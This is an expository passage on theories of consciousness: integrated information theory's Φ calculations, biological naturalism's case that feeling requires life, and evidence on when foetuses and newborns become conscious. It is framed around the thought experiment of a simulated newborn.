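The mathematics is easiest to follow with two units, A and B, each of which is on or off. At every step, A takes B's old state and B takes A's. If A is on and B is off, then at the next step A is certain to be off and B is certain to be on.

Now cut the connection from A to B, and let a coin toss decide what B does next. The chance of reaching that same next state falls from 1 to ½. IIT measures the loss in *ibits*, or intrinsic bits:

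1 × log<sub>2</sub>(1 ÷ ½) = 1 ibit.

Cutting the other connection also loses 1 ibit. The theory includes a similar calculation for causes, which runs backwards from the present state to the previous one. Since every cut loses information, the pair counts as one thing, and its *system integrated information*, written φ<sub>s</sub>, is above zero.

Suppose instead that B copies A but A ignores B. A cut that removes only B's influence on A then changes nothing, because B has no influence on A. IIT calculates φ<sub>s</sub> from the cut that makes the least difference, so φ<sub>s</sub> is zero. The same is true of any *feed-forward* system, in which signals never return to where they started.

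Capital Φ measures how much structure a system that has passed this test contains. A part contributes only if it has both a cause and an effect within the system. In the loop, A and B both qualify. Each contributes 1 ibit for its link to the other and another 1 ibit because its cause and effect concern the same unit, so Φ is 4 ibits. In the one-way pair, A has an effect but no cause inside the pair, and B has a cause but no effect, so neither contributes and removing one of the loop's two connections destroys the whole structure.

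Φ depends far more on how the units are connected than on how many there are. *IIT 4.0* compares six units in a ring, which have a Φ of 7.65 ibits, with six units in a densely connected lattice, which have a Φ of 11,452 ibits.

A unit can also contribute while it is silent. In a network of five units with a Φ of 22.26 ibits, switching one unit off lowers Φ only slightly, but disabling it so that it can never switch on lowers Φ to 3.35 ibits. IIT therefore has the unusual implication that if the surgeon cuts a connection between two silent neurons during a headache, the headache should change, provided those neurons are part of the system that has it.

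### Four gates and 117

Two machines can do the same thing and still differ in Φ. *IIT 4.0* describes three electronic tollbooths that open after eight coins. Each has three internal units and passes through eight internal states in the same order, but the connections between the units differ. One has a Φ of 21.01 ibits and another 3.64. The third splits into three tiny systems because some of its connections run only one way.

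*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) applies the same reasoning to a computer that simulates a circuit of four logic gates, P, Q, R and S. The computer is a very simple stored-program machine with 117 units, including memory registers and a clock. It stores the circuit's rules in memory, computes what each gate would do next, and reproduces every change of state. With another program in memory, it would simulate a different circuit.

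| | Circuit PQRS | Computer simulating it |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| A single whole? | Yes | No, φ<sub>s</sub> = 0 |
| Φ | 391.25 ibits | under 6 ibits |

Chandaria and colleagues report the Φ values. The computer's value can only describe the fragments it divides into, because the computer as a whole is reducible. Tononi and colleagues call the computer an aggregate of "dust". They say the fragments include the registers and the clock, and that the fragments' tiny cause-effect structures would be the same whichever circuit the computer was simulating.

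The one-way pair helps to explain why a computer does not form a single integrated system. Its clock sets the timing of the other parts, but they normally have no effect on the clock. A cut that removes only their influence on the clock therefore changes nothing, however busy the machine is.

Findlay and colleagues say their result contrasts sharply with computational functionalism, but some functionalists can accept much of it. Chandaria and colleagues point out that the circuit and the computer have the same inputs and outputs but different algorithms. Chalmers can also agree that the computer wouldn't share the circuit's experience, if the computer's 117 gates lack the separate region he requires for each component of a computation. The result is a serious problem for input-output functionalists, who must treat the two machines alike.

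### A newborn on two kinds of hardware

Suppose an ordinary computer perfectly simulates a newborn's brain, neuron by neuron. According to IIT, the simulated newborn would not have a newborn's experience, and its simulated parents would not feel grief if it died. Each of the computer's registers might have some minimal experience, but that experience would be the same if the computer were simulating a storm, and it wouldn't change when the simulated infant died.

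Tononi and Koch, in *Consciousness*, compare this with a simulation of a giant star, which doesn't bend space-time around the computer. Their comparison is better supported than Searle's rainstorm, because bending space-time is a causal power of real mass and IIT identifies experience with a causal power too. But the comparison depends on that identification, which functionalists reject.

The theory does not require living cells. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) says that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural one would be conscious in the same sense as we are. *The Problem with Phi*, a critique of the theory, reports Tononi and Koch's view that a *neuromorphic* device, whose electronics have connections and dynamics like the brain's, would be conscious, but an emulation on a conventional computer would not. Under the theory, engineers could therefore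 give the newborn experience by building a physical component for every neuron and wiring the components as in a brain. Its nervous system would then no longer exist only inside the program, so the newborn would be more like a visitor with a silicon brain than an inhabitant.

IIT also has definite implications for the woman whom scientists turn into an inhabitant step by step. Her experience could survive the disconnection of her brain and the replacement of her neurons, provided the chips preserve the cause-effect structure. It disappears when a single conventional computer takes over from all the chips, but she would still finish a sentence she had begun about how much she misses her child.

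*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) uses gradual replacement of this kind to criticise IIT's denial that a flawless brain simulation could be conscious. Supporters of IIT accept the strange consequence because they think consciousness depends on what a system is, not on what it does. Their position is consistent, but it means rejecting Chalmers's assumption that a rational person can't be so badly wrong about her own experience.

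### Which parts, and how many minds?

The claim about conventional computers depends on what IIT's supporters treat as a unit. They allow a group of smaller parts, such as transistors, to count as one unit if the group is itself irreducible, and the theory requires a search for the *grain* at which φ<sub>s</sub> is highest. A simulated neuron may still have no group of its own, because a conventional processor handles the neurons one after another.

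Even if somebody found such groups, the exclusion postulate could still rule the newborn out. When overlapping sets of parts each have some integrated information, the postulate allows only the set with the most to be conscious. *IIT 4.0* gives an example with three units. Unit A alone has a φ<sub>s</sub> of 0.04 ibits, A and B together have 0.17, and all three have 0.13. Only the pair is conscious, and the three-unit system has no experience of its own, even though it is quite well integrated.

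Suppose the computer had a newborn's structure at some coarse grain, with a φ<sub>s</sub> of 0.13, and a memory register within it had a φ<sub>s</sub> of 0.17. Under exclusion, the register would have an experience and the newborn wouldn't, though both could if exclusion were dropped.

The argument for exclusion is weaker than the argument for integration. It's plausible that each experience has a border, since nobody sees behind their own head. But this doesn't show that two experiences can't share physical parts, just as a country's border doesn't show that it can't be part of a continent. To rule out such overlap, IIT's supporters use the principle that "what exists is what exists the most". They offer this as a good explanation, and a critic can reject it without denying anything obvious about experience.

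Kanai and Ma question both the units and exclusion. They agree with IIT that the structure responsible for consciousness must belong to the system itself. But they think that classifying the machine as a digital computer, and then taking its hardware elements as the units, imposes an outsider's view. A machine's own units might be mixtures of many hardware variables, like the weighted mixtures of neurons that researchers found in the network that compared pairs of pictures. Kanai and Ma also allow that one system can have experiences at several grains at once, though they don't claim that exclusion is false. If one system can, a simulated newborn could feel something whatever was true of the registers.

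The objection about units isn't entirely fair to IIT, which does compare different groupings of elements. But groups are not the only possible units, and a search that leaves out mixtures might miss the best unit. Kanai and Ma don't identify a set of mixtures with a brain's organisation in a conventional computer. They have shown that Findlay and colleagues' conclusion needs two extra assumptions, but that is far from showing that the simulated newborn is conscious.

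### A test on 256 people

The Cogitate Consortium ran an unusually careful test of IIT, reported in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025). Supporters of IIT and of global workspace theory agreed in advance on what each theory predicted and what would count as failure. Neutral researchers then collected and analysed the data.

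The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each for between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds. The researchers scanned 120 of them with functional MRI and recorded the magnetic fields from the brains of another 102. The remaining 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls.

| | IIT | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the information about a picture? | Predicted: mainly the back of the cortex. Found there: category and orientation | Predicted: the front of the cortex too. Found there: category, but not identity, and little sign of orientation |
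| How long does the activity last? | Predicted: as long as the picture. Found at 25 of 657 electrodes, though information about orientation faded | Predicted: a burst when the picture appears and another when it goes. Found at none of 655 electrodes in the main analysis |
| Which areas synchronise? | Predicted: areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts. Found: only brief synchrony | Predicted: the front with areas that recognise faces or objects. Not found by the planned measure, but found by an exploratory one |

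The most direct challenge to IIT was the lack of sustained synchrony. This isn't conclusive because the patients had only 12 electrodes in the early visual areas where the synchrony should have appeared, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The missing second burst is harder for workspace theorists to explain, since the same equipment detected such bursts elsewhere in the brain. The consortium declined to name a winner. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* reports that neither central prediction survived intact, and notes that workspace theorists have published their own reading of the data. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up in monkeys and mice.

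We can't learn much about simulated infants from any of this. Ferrante and colleagues say they tested each theory's proposal about where consciousness resides in the brain because it's difficult to test the mathematics directly. IIT's supporters could keep Φ and choose another place if the back of the cortex were ruled out, and functionalists could respond to a confirmation by saying that the important functions happen there.

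### The charge of pseudoscience

In 2023, after the consortium announced its first results, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. They complained that the press was treating it as a leading, well-tested theory when the experiments hadn't tested its core claims. They also listed consequences they found hard to believe, including that very early human foetuses are probably conscious and that an idle grid of logic gates could be.

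The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had raised a similar problem years before. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, he argues that IIT implies a simple error-correcting circuit would be vastly more conscious than a person if it were big enough. In a 14-page rebuttal, Tononi accepted that a large enough grid would be conscious. He suggested that Aaronson stare at a blank wall, since the experience of empty space is also rich in structure. This consequence doesn't necessarily refute IIT, but it makes the theory harder to trust about machines. If our intuitions are no guide to whether a grid feels anything, IIT's supporters can't appeal to the intuition that a computer feels nothing.

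In 2025 Tononi and colleagues replied to the letter, arguing that the dispute was between two paradigms and that their critics assumed a computational view of the mind. Others, including Seth, thought the label was wrong even if the theory had serious problems.

IIT's supporters agreed in advance to a test and the theory failed part of it, so "pseudoscience" does seem too strong a word. IIT also offers an explanation of why the cerebellum contributes nothing to consciousness despite having several times as many neurons as the cortex. On this account, the reason is that the cerebellum's wiring divides it into many nearly separate modules. Measures of brain complexity inspired by IIT have helped doctors tell conscious patients from unconscious ones, although other theories might also predict more complex activity in a conscious brain.

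But the critics are right that nobody has tested the part of the theory that matters for simulations. Nobody can even do the calculation for a brain, because the number of possible relations grows too quickly with the number of units. A system of *n* units can have up to 2<sup>(2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1)</sup> − 1 relations, which is 32,767 for four units and about nine billion billion for six. The cortex of the Tokyo foetus model has 2.6 million units.

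### What no behaviour could confirm

The unfolding argument is a more general objection to the theory's scientific standing, and IIT's own supporters provided an example for it. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, which sets out an earlier version of the theory, compares a looped network with a feed-forward one that gives the same outputs for at least four steps. According to IIT, the looped network is conscious and the feed-forward one is a "zombie", though not in the strict sense.

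No experiment that relies on behaviour could confirm that difference. Such an experiment also could not distinguish a simulated mother on a conventional computer from one on neuromorphic hardware, because both would answer every question about their grief in the same words.

IIT's supporters can answer that they don't need reports from machines. They can test the theory on people, whose reports we already trust, and then apply it to everything else, much as physicists apply laws tested on Earth to the inside of a star. The method is reasonable, but it requires evidence from people that favours IIT over its rivals. Such evidence is hard to get because human brains have what both IIT and its rivals say consciousness requires, which is also the difficulty with Block's meat machines.

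IIT predicts that experience will change when a surgeon disables silent neurons, even if the brain's activity stays the same. Asking the patient can't test this prediction either. If *all* of the activity stays the same, so does the activity that produces speech, and the patient will say that her headache feels exactly as it did before. Functionalists have the same problem, since they expect both simulated mothers to grieve and can't confirm it by asking either of them.

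## The argument that feeling requires a living body

According to integrated information theory, a newborn made of silicon could have experiences if engineers connected its parts in the right way. Biological naturalists think the right wiring isn't enough, because feeling is part of staying alive. In their view, only something that is alive, or doing something very similar, can feel.

### Why gestation is the hardest case

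A human embryo starts as a single cell. It takes in sugar, oxygen and other materials from its mother, makes new cells out of them, and builds most of the placenta it will feed through. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this kind of self-production *autopoiesis*, in which a network of processes keeps remaking the parts that carry it out and the boundary between those parts and their surroundings. Seth contrasts living things with a car factory, which makes cars but doesn't make itself.

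A simulated embryo grows only in the sense that the computer stores more numbers about it each day. On the day of the birth, the machine contains the same silicon as on the day of conception. A simulation of an adult's afternoon can take her body for granted, but gestation consists almost entirely of a body making itself, and the computer never does that. (The Tokyo foetus model doesn't even represent it, since the model has no internal organs and never grows.)

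One objection is that the computer may have a metabolism of its own, because it uses energy and gives off heat. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* answers that the hardware has no stake in whether a particular algorithm survives. Electricity keeps the machine running whether the simulated infant thrives or dies.

The two embryos do differ, but it isn't obvious what the difference has to do with feeling. An eight-cell embryo makes itself just as much as an eight-month foetus does, and few people think the eight-cell embryo feels anything. Biological naturalists need a further argument to connect being alive with feeling.

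### From regulating a body to feeling

Seth's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To stay alive, an animal has to keep its temperature, blood sugar and many other things within limits.
2. Its brain does this by predicting the signals that should arrive from inside the body, and reacting when the real signals differ.
3. In vision, the brain uses predictions mainly to work out what is there. In regulating the body it uses them mainly for control, so a prediction can act as a target. If the brain predicts a normal temperature and the signals report a lower one, it can make the prediction come true by making the body shiver.
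4. Conscious experiences are the contents of the brain's predictions. The ones it uses for vision are about objects in space, and the ones it uses for control feel good or bad.
5. Regulation doesn't stop at the level of the whole brain. Each neuron also has to keep itself alive, and how it does so affects when it fires.
6. So the process behind experience can't be separated from the living material that carries it out.
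7. So only living things are conscious.

Steps 3 and 4 are attractive because they explain why hunger feels bad and isn't just information about the stomach. But a program can also predict, compare and correct, so a functionalist could accept everything up to step 4. The argument that feeling requires life therefore depends on steps 5 and 6. Seth's best evidence for step 5 is a 2023 study by Chintaluri and Vogels, which suggests that some spikes protect a neuron from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. The same spike may therefore both carry a signal and help maintain the cell. That is a good reason to include metabolism in a simulation of a neuron, but it doesn't show that simulated metabolism would be inadequate.

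Seth tries to close this gap with the *free energy principle*. To stay alive, a body has to keep within a small fraction of its possible states. The principle's supporters argue that it can do this by keeping its prediction errors small, which amounts to minimising a statistical quantity called variational free energy. Metabolism runs on free energy in the older sense, the energy available to do work. Seth suggests that minimising one is, in some physical sense, the same as minimising the other, though he says researchers still debate this.

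One result he uses is Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules at body temperature. But the principle applies to computer memory as much as to brains, so it can't show that prediction has to happen in something alive.

Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the biological approach but thinks Seth's ambitious use of prediction is probably a mistake. Seth also makes a more modest claim, which he considers easier to defend, that we can understand human experience only if we remember that we are living things. This claim is compatible with a simulated infant having feelings.

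### Having something at stake

The *enactive* tradition, which includes the philosopher Evan Thompson, starts from self-production instead of prediction. A bacterium must keep rebuilding itself, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it, regardless of what any observer thinks. According to Campero and colleagues, Thompson holds that the self-producing character of life implies consciousness. Enactivists also think that the body and its interactions with its surroundings, not only the brain, sustain consciousness.

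Meincke (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Living Consciousness*, similarly argues that life is experiential by its nature because living things have purposes of their own. If so, a biological embryo has some kind of experience from the start. Seth doesn't go this far, and suggests that some forms of life may not need to combine many kinds of signal to survive, and so may not be conscious. A functionalist will ask why combining the signals isn't enough for consciousness by itself.

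Bishop and Nasuto apply the idea of self-production to meaning. They describe a "tin-can robot" with sensors, motors and a clever program, but engineers make all its parts. The robot could go to its charger when its battery ran low, but in their view a low battery doesn't matter to it the way hunger matters to an animal, because the robot isn't working to keep itself in existence.

Bishop and Nasuto borrow the philosopher Mark Bickhard's account of how a brain's states can be correct or incorrect without anyone to interpret them. A state is correct if acting on it helps the organism maintain itself. If an infant's brain treats something as food and swallowing it keeps her alive, that state was correct. This is a sensible explanation of where a brain's states get their meaning. It also seems to work for a simulated infant, whose brain state is correct if swallowing keeps her simulated body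 going, so Bishop and Nasuto have to insist that only physical self-maintenance counts.

Bishop and Nasuto don't think living tissue alone is enough for feeling. Nasuto and colleagues grew rat neurons on a grid of electrodes and connected them to a small robot, so that the neurons received signals from its sensors and steered it. Bishop and Nasuto say that the robot showed no evidence of agency or understanding, and that it lacked the organisation of a whole living body. But a dish of neurons might feel something without being able to show it, so the robot illustrates their view but is weak evidence for it.

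Bishop and Nasuto's strongest claim comes from the biologist Robert Rosen and his student Aloisius Louie. In an organism, the parts that make things are made by the organism, and Louie argued mathematically that this kind of closure is all or nothing. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that nobody could achieve it by adding parts to a machine. That doesn't follow, because being a loop is also all or nothing, yet you can make a loop by adding links to a chain and joining the last to the first. Even if no machine could have this closure, Bishop and Nasuto would still need to show that feeling depends on it.

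### A newborn runs low on sugar

Suppose that one of the simulated infants is born alive but won't feed. The program stores her blood glucose as a variable, *G*, which starts at 4 millimoles per litre and falls by 0.5 every hour. When *G* is below 2.5, the program multiplies the strength of her muscles by *G* / 2.5. (These numbers are invented, and a detailed simulation would calculate the weakness from her cells.)

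| Hours after birth | *G* | Muscle strength | In the nursery | In the computer room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 100% | A loud cry | Normal power supply |
| 4 | 2.0 | 80% | A quieter cry | Normal power supply |
| 6 | 1.0 | 40% | A limp infant who barely cries | Normal power supply |
| 8 | 0 | 0% | A dead infant | Normal power supply |

At the level of the infant, her life is at stake. If a simulated nurse gives her sugar at six hours, *G* rises and she recovers; otherwise, her neurons stop firing and her heart stops beating. These are facts about how her world works, and they give the nurse good reason to hurry.

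Nothing that happens to the infant's body threatens the hardware. A low value of *G* is a different pattern of bits from a high one, but it doesn't leave any transistor short of current, and the computer goes on updating the nursery after the infant dies. The computer needs only electricity and cooling. If a technician unplugged it at her birth, the infant would stop with her blood sugar at a healthy 4.0, and nothing in her body could have warned her.

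A biological infant's brain runs on the same sugar that it monitors, so when sugar is low, her neurons receive a signal and also run short of fuel themselves. The biochemist Nick Lane thinks that feeling has its roots in this direct physical effect. As Chandaria and colleagues explain, cells and the mitochondria inside them, which release energy from food, keep a voltage across their membranes. It can be about 150 millivolts across 5 nanometres, a field of 30 million volts per metre. When fuel or oxygen runs low, the field changes and alters the shapes of thousands of proteins at once, and the cell senses the shortage through these physical changes.

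This is the clearest difference between the two infants that a biological naturalist can point to, but it's hard to say which part of it matters. Suppose engineers connect *G* to the power supply, so that the computer gets less power and slows down as the infant's sugar falls, and destroys itself when she dies. It would be very odd if installing this connection made her feel hungry. Bishop and Nasuto wouldn't accept that it did either, since the computer still wouldn't be making or repairing itself. So physical danger to the hardware isn't enough, and the naturalists have to explain why self-repair would make the difference.

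### What does metabolism do for feeling?

Functionalists can argue that if metabolism matters to hunger because of its effects, such as changing how easily neurons fire, releasing hormones, or making food seem more urgent than anything else, then the programmers can simulate all of those effects. If it matters in some way that has nothing to do with its effects on the rest of the infant, it's hard to see why anyone should think it produces a feeling. Chandaria and colleagues report that functionalists suspect self-maintenance is only the route by which consciousness happened to evolve on Earth.

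Kanai and Ma ask critics to name what a simulation lacks, but accept that a digital one may not be conscious if consciousness depends on metabolic cycles. Biological naturalists can answer that the simulated infant burns no fuel and rebuilds no cells, but they find it harder to say why this matters. Schwitzgebel complains in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* that it isn't always clear which property of animals computers are supposed to lack, or why it's important. Kleiner adds in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems.

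Seth answers that some functions, such as digestion, involve a particular material by definition. If feeling requires metabolism in this sense, simulating metabolism won't produce feeling. He doesn't mind if biologists eventually describe the relevant properties of living things as very fine-grained functions, because "life would still matter". This brings him close to functionalists like Cao, who think that biology matters because of the detailed functions it performs. If calculating the effects of those functions isn't the same as performing them, Seth and these functionalists could all agree that the simulated infant feels nothing.

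The reply lets Seth avoid the dilemma, but it doesn't show that feeling is like digestion. His best positive reason is that connecting feeling with life helps to explain feeling. But the explanation of why hunger feels bad seems to rely on the brain's control of blood sugar. The simulated infant's brain also controls her blood sugar, and nothing in the explanation requires the sugar to be real. Seth points out that every known conscious being is alive, but every one is also made of carbon compounds, and he doesn't conclude that consciousness requires carbon.

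### Pausing, copying and starting again

The people running the computer can pause the simulation, save a copy, and resume it a year later. If the simulated infant then dies, they can return to the copy and feed her. They could also run two copies and feed the infant in only one. Nobody can do this with a biological infant, whose brain cells begin to die within minutes without oxygen.

Some biological naturalists think feeling requires the possibility of permanent death. Chandaria and colleagues describe the view of Bennett and others that "death grounds meaning". On this view, processing information has no felt quality of its own unless the system doing it could really cease to exist. If the operators can always bring the simulated infant back, she seems to have nothing to lose.

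A more technical version of the argument uses the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's distinction between *mortal* and *immortal* computation. Ordinary software is immortal because the same program gives the same result on any suitable computer and can outlast every machine that runs it. This requires constant error correction, which uses energy. Seth argues that brains are too efficient to work this way. If they compute at all, their computations are probably mortal, meaning that they are inseparable from the particular tissue that carries them out.

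If this is right, nobody will ever move a person's mind from one machine to another like a file. The claim is less of a problem for the simulated infant, because an immortal program could still simulate a mortal computation. Seth acknowledges that, on some readings of computational functionalism, a good enough simulation of this kind would be conscious.

The argument about death is weaker. Suppose the infant is sentient and has no backup, and a technician then saves a copy to a disk in another building. The disk is as idle as Olympia's spare machines, and nothing changes in the running program, so it would be strange if her hunger stopped hurting. Similarly, if surgeons could copy a man atom by atom, his toothache would hurt just as much afterwards.

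Some living things can be paused too. Fertility clinics freeze human embryos, which almost stops their metabolism, and some become healthy babies after years in storage. A frozen embryo presumably feels nothing, but a functionalist would say the same about a paused simulation.

In a sense, the computer's history also can't be undone. When the operators reload the copy from noon, they restore an earlier pattern, but they don't get back the electricity the machine used or the heat it gave off. If the infant suffered between noon and three o'clock, that suffering still happened, even though nobody in the restarted simulation remembers it.

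### Which machines might qualify

Few biological naturalists say that no artificial thing could ever be conscious, and they disagree about what it would need:

| Who | What a machine would need |
|---|---|
| Seth | To be alive in some relevant sense, though not necessarily carbon-based |
| Bishop and Nasuto | To organise and maintain itself as living things do, whatever it's made of |
| Milinković and Aru, as described by Chandaria and colleagues | Continuous processes, from the smallest parts to the whole, that can't be separated from one another or from the machine's use of energy |
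| Godfrey-Smith | Large-scale electrical rhythms like a brain's in the hardware itself |

An ordinary computer running a simulated infant meets none of these requirements.

Godfrey-Smith's version of the argument is the least demanding. His doubts about silicon copies of neurons rest partly on metabolism, but *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness* (Godfrey-Smith, 2026) concentrates on the slow rhythms that spread across large parts of the brain. He accepts that a computer can give a kind of physical reality to the network of spikes, but not to these rhythms. Suitable hardware would need something like cell membranes, and the sizes and shapes of its parts would have to affect the rhythms. He thinks such a machine might not be fully alive.

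Ruffini, in *Computation & Consciousness*, objects that Godfrey-Smith's case depends on an ambiguity in the mathematical meaning of "computation". Seth, for example, normally uses the word for the step-by-step procedures of digital computers, but notes that some continuous processes also count under broader definitions. But even if the brain's rhythms count as computation, it doesn't follow that a digital chip would have them.

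Some real things are hard to classify. A robot that had to find its own power and avoid damage would have real needs, and Seth allows that it could regulate itself in a real but non-biological way. It still wouldn't produce its own parts. A brain organoid, a small lump of brain tissue grown in a laboratory, is alive, but it usually has no body to regulate and no surroundings to act in. *Diverse Intelligence*, a commentary on Seth's article, argues that hybrids of evolved and engineered materials make it very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what could be conscious.

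*Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) suggests asking whether a system can be a "self-maintaining informational individual" rather than whether it's biological. If maintaining a pattern of information is enough to count as self-maintaining, a simulated infant who fed whenever *G* got low might qualify, and the view would be hard to distinguish from functionalism.

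### Can experiments help?

The most relevant experiments are about brain rhythms. Godfrey-Smith describes work by Martyna Grabowska and colleagues, who could tell from rhythms in a fly's brain which object it was attending to. When they used a reward circuit to draw the fly's attention to an object it normally found less interesting, the rhythms changed too. Researchers have also improved people's performance on memory tasks by using a device on the scalp to bring a slow brain rhythm into closer synchrony.

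Godfrey-Smith cautions that the fly experiment would be more convincing if the researchers had changed the rhythms directly, and that many neuroscientists think the rhythms are only by-products. Jellyfish-like animals, which probably aren't conscious, also have simple versions of these rhythms. Attention and memory aren't the same as feeling, so even proof that the rhythms help with both would leave the main question open.

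Evidence about metabolism is harder to interpret. Lane proposes that anaesthetics work by disrupting processes in mitochondria. If he's right, cutting off part of cells' energy supply can remove consciousness. But neurons that are short of energy also stop processing information normally, so a functionalist would expect the same result.

Bishop and Nasuto cite recent experiments on *Stentor*, a single-celled organism that contracts when disturbed. After repeated disturbances it contracts less often, and the chemistry behind this resembles the chemistry of learning in animals' synapses. This is impressive for a creature with no neurons, but it isn't evidence that *Stentor* feels anything, since a few lines of code can also learn to ignore a repeated signal.

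Chandaria and colleagues take a rough comparison from Block. At one stage of their lives, comb jellies have a nervous system that signals electrically except where it meets the outside world, where it has chemical synapses. The strong candidates for consciousness all have neurons that signal to each other chemically, and comb jellies aren't among those candidates. But comb jellies also differ from animals with chemical signalling in many other ways, including brain complexity.

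Researchers may be able to settle the narrower question of whether they can predict a brain's activity from spikes alone or also need to know about its metabolism. Seth mentions new methods, which they could apply to a brain, for measuring whether one level of a system is enough to predict what happens next at that level. If they need metabolism, the programmers will have to add more variables, and the simulated infant will weaken more realistically as her blood sugar falls, though Seth could still object that the simulation contains no real sugar.

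## Judging and treating a simulated newborn while the question is open

Real foetuses have living cells, a metabolism and physical wiring, so the main objections to simulated feeling don't apply to them. Scientists still disagree about when they start to feel anything, and neither a foetus nor a newborn can tell them. Getting this wrong can be terrible. Frohlich recalls in *When does the first spark of human consciousness ignite?* that surgeons operated on many infants without anaesthetic as recently as the 1980s. Anaesthesia can cause breathing problems in infants, but he suspects that doctors either gave that risk too much weight or ignored the possibility that infants suffer.

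### When a real foetus might begin to feel

Most estimates of when experience could begin start from the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that passes signals from the senses to the cortex. Its connections to the cortex begin to be established at about 24 to 28 weeks of pregnancy. In *Consciousness in the cradle*, Bayne, Frohlich and colleagues (2023) point out that most theories of consciousness require both the thalamus and the cortex, and therefore put the earliest possible date for experience at 24 to 26 weeks. Frohlich, Bayne and colleagues (2023), in *Not with a “zap” but with a “beep”*, put it at 26 weeks. Before then, almost no signals from the senses reach the cortex, and Frohlich thinks the foetus is probably in a state like deep sleep.

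Even this lower limit is uncertain. Reissland (2026) notes in *Can We Talk About Fetal Consciousness?* that some researchers think the system works by 25 weeks and others think it doesn't work until the child is about a year old.

A foetus with working connections might also be asleep. According to Koch, in Scientific American's *When Does Consciousness Arise in Human Babies?* (2009), a foetus late in pregnancy spends 95 per cent of its time in one of two kinds of sleep, with brief transitions between them. It is kept asleep by oxygen pressure as low as at the top of Mount Everest and by several sedatives that the placenta and the foetus produce, including two steroids that act as anaesthetics. When experimenters closed off a foetal lamb's umbilical cord but kept the lamb supplied with oxygen, it moved and breathed continuously. Koch bets that a foetus feels nothing and that the shock of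 birth wakes it up. He admits that adults dream in one of the two kinds of sleep, but he doubts that a foetus has anything to dream about.

The theories of consciousness from earlier sections give very different dates:

| View | When experience begins |
|---|---|
| Brainstem theories | Probably in the last three months of pregnancy |
| Integrated information theory | Near birth, going by a rough stand-in for Φ |
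| Global workspace theory | Unclear; newborns have some kind of workspace, but it may not be global enough |
| Recurrent processing theory | About seven months after birth, at least for vision |
| Higher-order theories | Late in the traditional versions, which require concepts; possibly much earlier in newer ones |

These dates come from Bayne and colleagues, except those for the brainstem theories. Bayne and colleagues look at when the signs that go with consciousness in adults first appear, without choosing between the theories. Frohlich's own prediction is that experience starts near birth or a little earlier.

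For *A survey of views about infant consciousness* (2026), Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers polled people at two conferences. Of the 247 who replied, 75 per cent thought that newborns are conscious and 9 per cent thought they aren't. The largest group, 44 per cent, thought consciousness begins between 24 weeks and birth, and 13 per cent put it earlier. About a fifth of those registered took part, and they may have had stronger views than the rest. Still, the view that newborns feel nothing is now clearly a minority one among people who study the subject.

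### Beeps in the womb

The best-known evidence from before birth comes from an experiment in Tübingen. For *Magnetoencephalographic signatures of conscious processing before birth* (2021), Moser, Schleger and colleagues played tones to 56 foetuses between 25 and 40 weeks old through a balloon resting against each mother's abdomen. Sensors around the abdomen picked up the faint magnetic fields from each foetus's brain.

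Each sequence had four tones. In one half of the test, the usual sequence was three identical tones followed by a different one. The foetus heard this 30 times, and then 180 more sequences, a quarter of which broke the pattern by ending with a fourth identical tone. A brain that only notices changes from one tone to the next should respond more to the usual sequence, while one that has learned the pattern should respond more to the four identical tones, even though nothing changes within them. The other half of the test swapped the roles of the two sequences.

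Moser and colleagues treat a response to a break in the longer pattern as a sign of conscious processing because an earlier study found this response in healthy adults and not in patients who were awake but unresponsive.

Usable brain signals came from 43 of the foetuses. Across the whole group, the brain's response to the last tone rose more when the sequence broke the longer pattern (P = 0.034). The effect was clear in foetuses of 35 weeks and older (P = 0.011) but was not detected in younger ones (P = 0.556). Among the older foetuses, it appeared only in those with a more variable heart rate, which is a sign of activity. This counts against the idea that the foetus sleeps through all outside stimuli.

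The evidence that the effect starts at 35 weeks is weaker than it looks. When the researchers tested directly whether age changed the effect, the result wasn't significant (P = 0.14). They also ran many tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and they call the study exploratory. A bigger problem is that a few lines of code could keep count of which sequence is more common. The response shows that a foetus near term can learn a pattern several seconds long, but somebody who agrees with Koch can say that it does so without feeling anything.

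The evidence from behaviour has the same weakness. Reissland describes an experiment in which pregnant women swallowed capsules of powdered kale or carrot. On ultrasound, foetuses exposed to kale made more faces that looked like crying, while those exposed to carrot made more that looked like laughter. The kale group made fewer crying faces at 36 weeks than at 32. After birth, the infants responded more favourably to the smell they already knew. Reissland thinks this goes beyond reflex and may reflect an early form of experience. The experiment is good evidence of memory, but memory may not be evidence of experience, since the single-celled *Stentor* also reacts less to a stimulus it has met before.

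The evidence about newborns is better. Bayne and colleagues cite brain scans of 428 newborns, which showed three large networks that adults also have. Activity in two of these networks already affected activity in the other, a link that researchers associate with consciousness in adults. Bayne and colleagues treat such findings as *one-way markers*, meaning that an infant who has the marker is probably conscious, but we can't conclude anything from its absence. They think we are justified in believing that an infant is conscious when several markers agree, and they don't rely on any single one.

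### Cortex or brainstem

All of this assumes that experience depends on the cortex. A minority of researchers think it starts in the brainstem, which connects the brain to the spinal cord and matures much earlier than the cortex.

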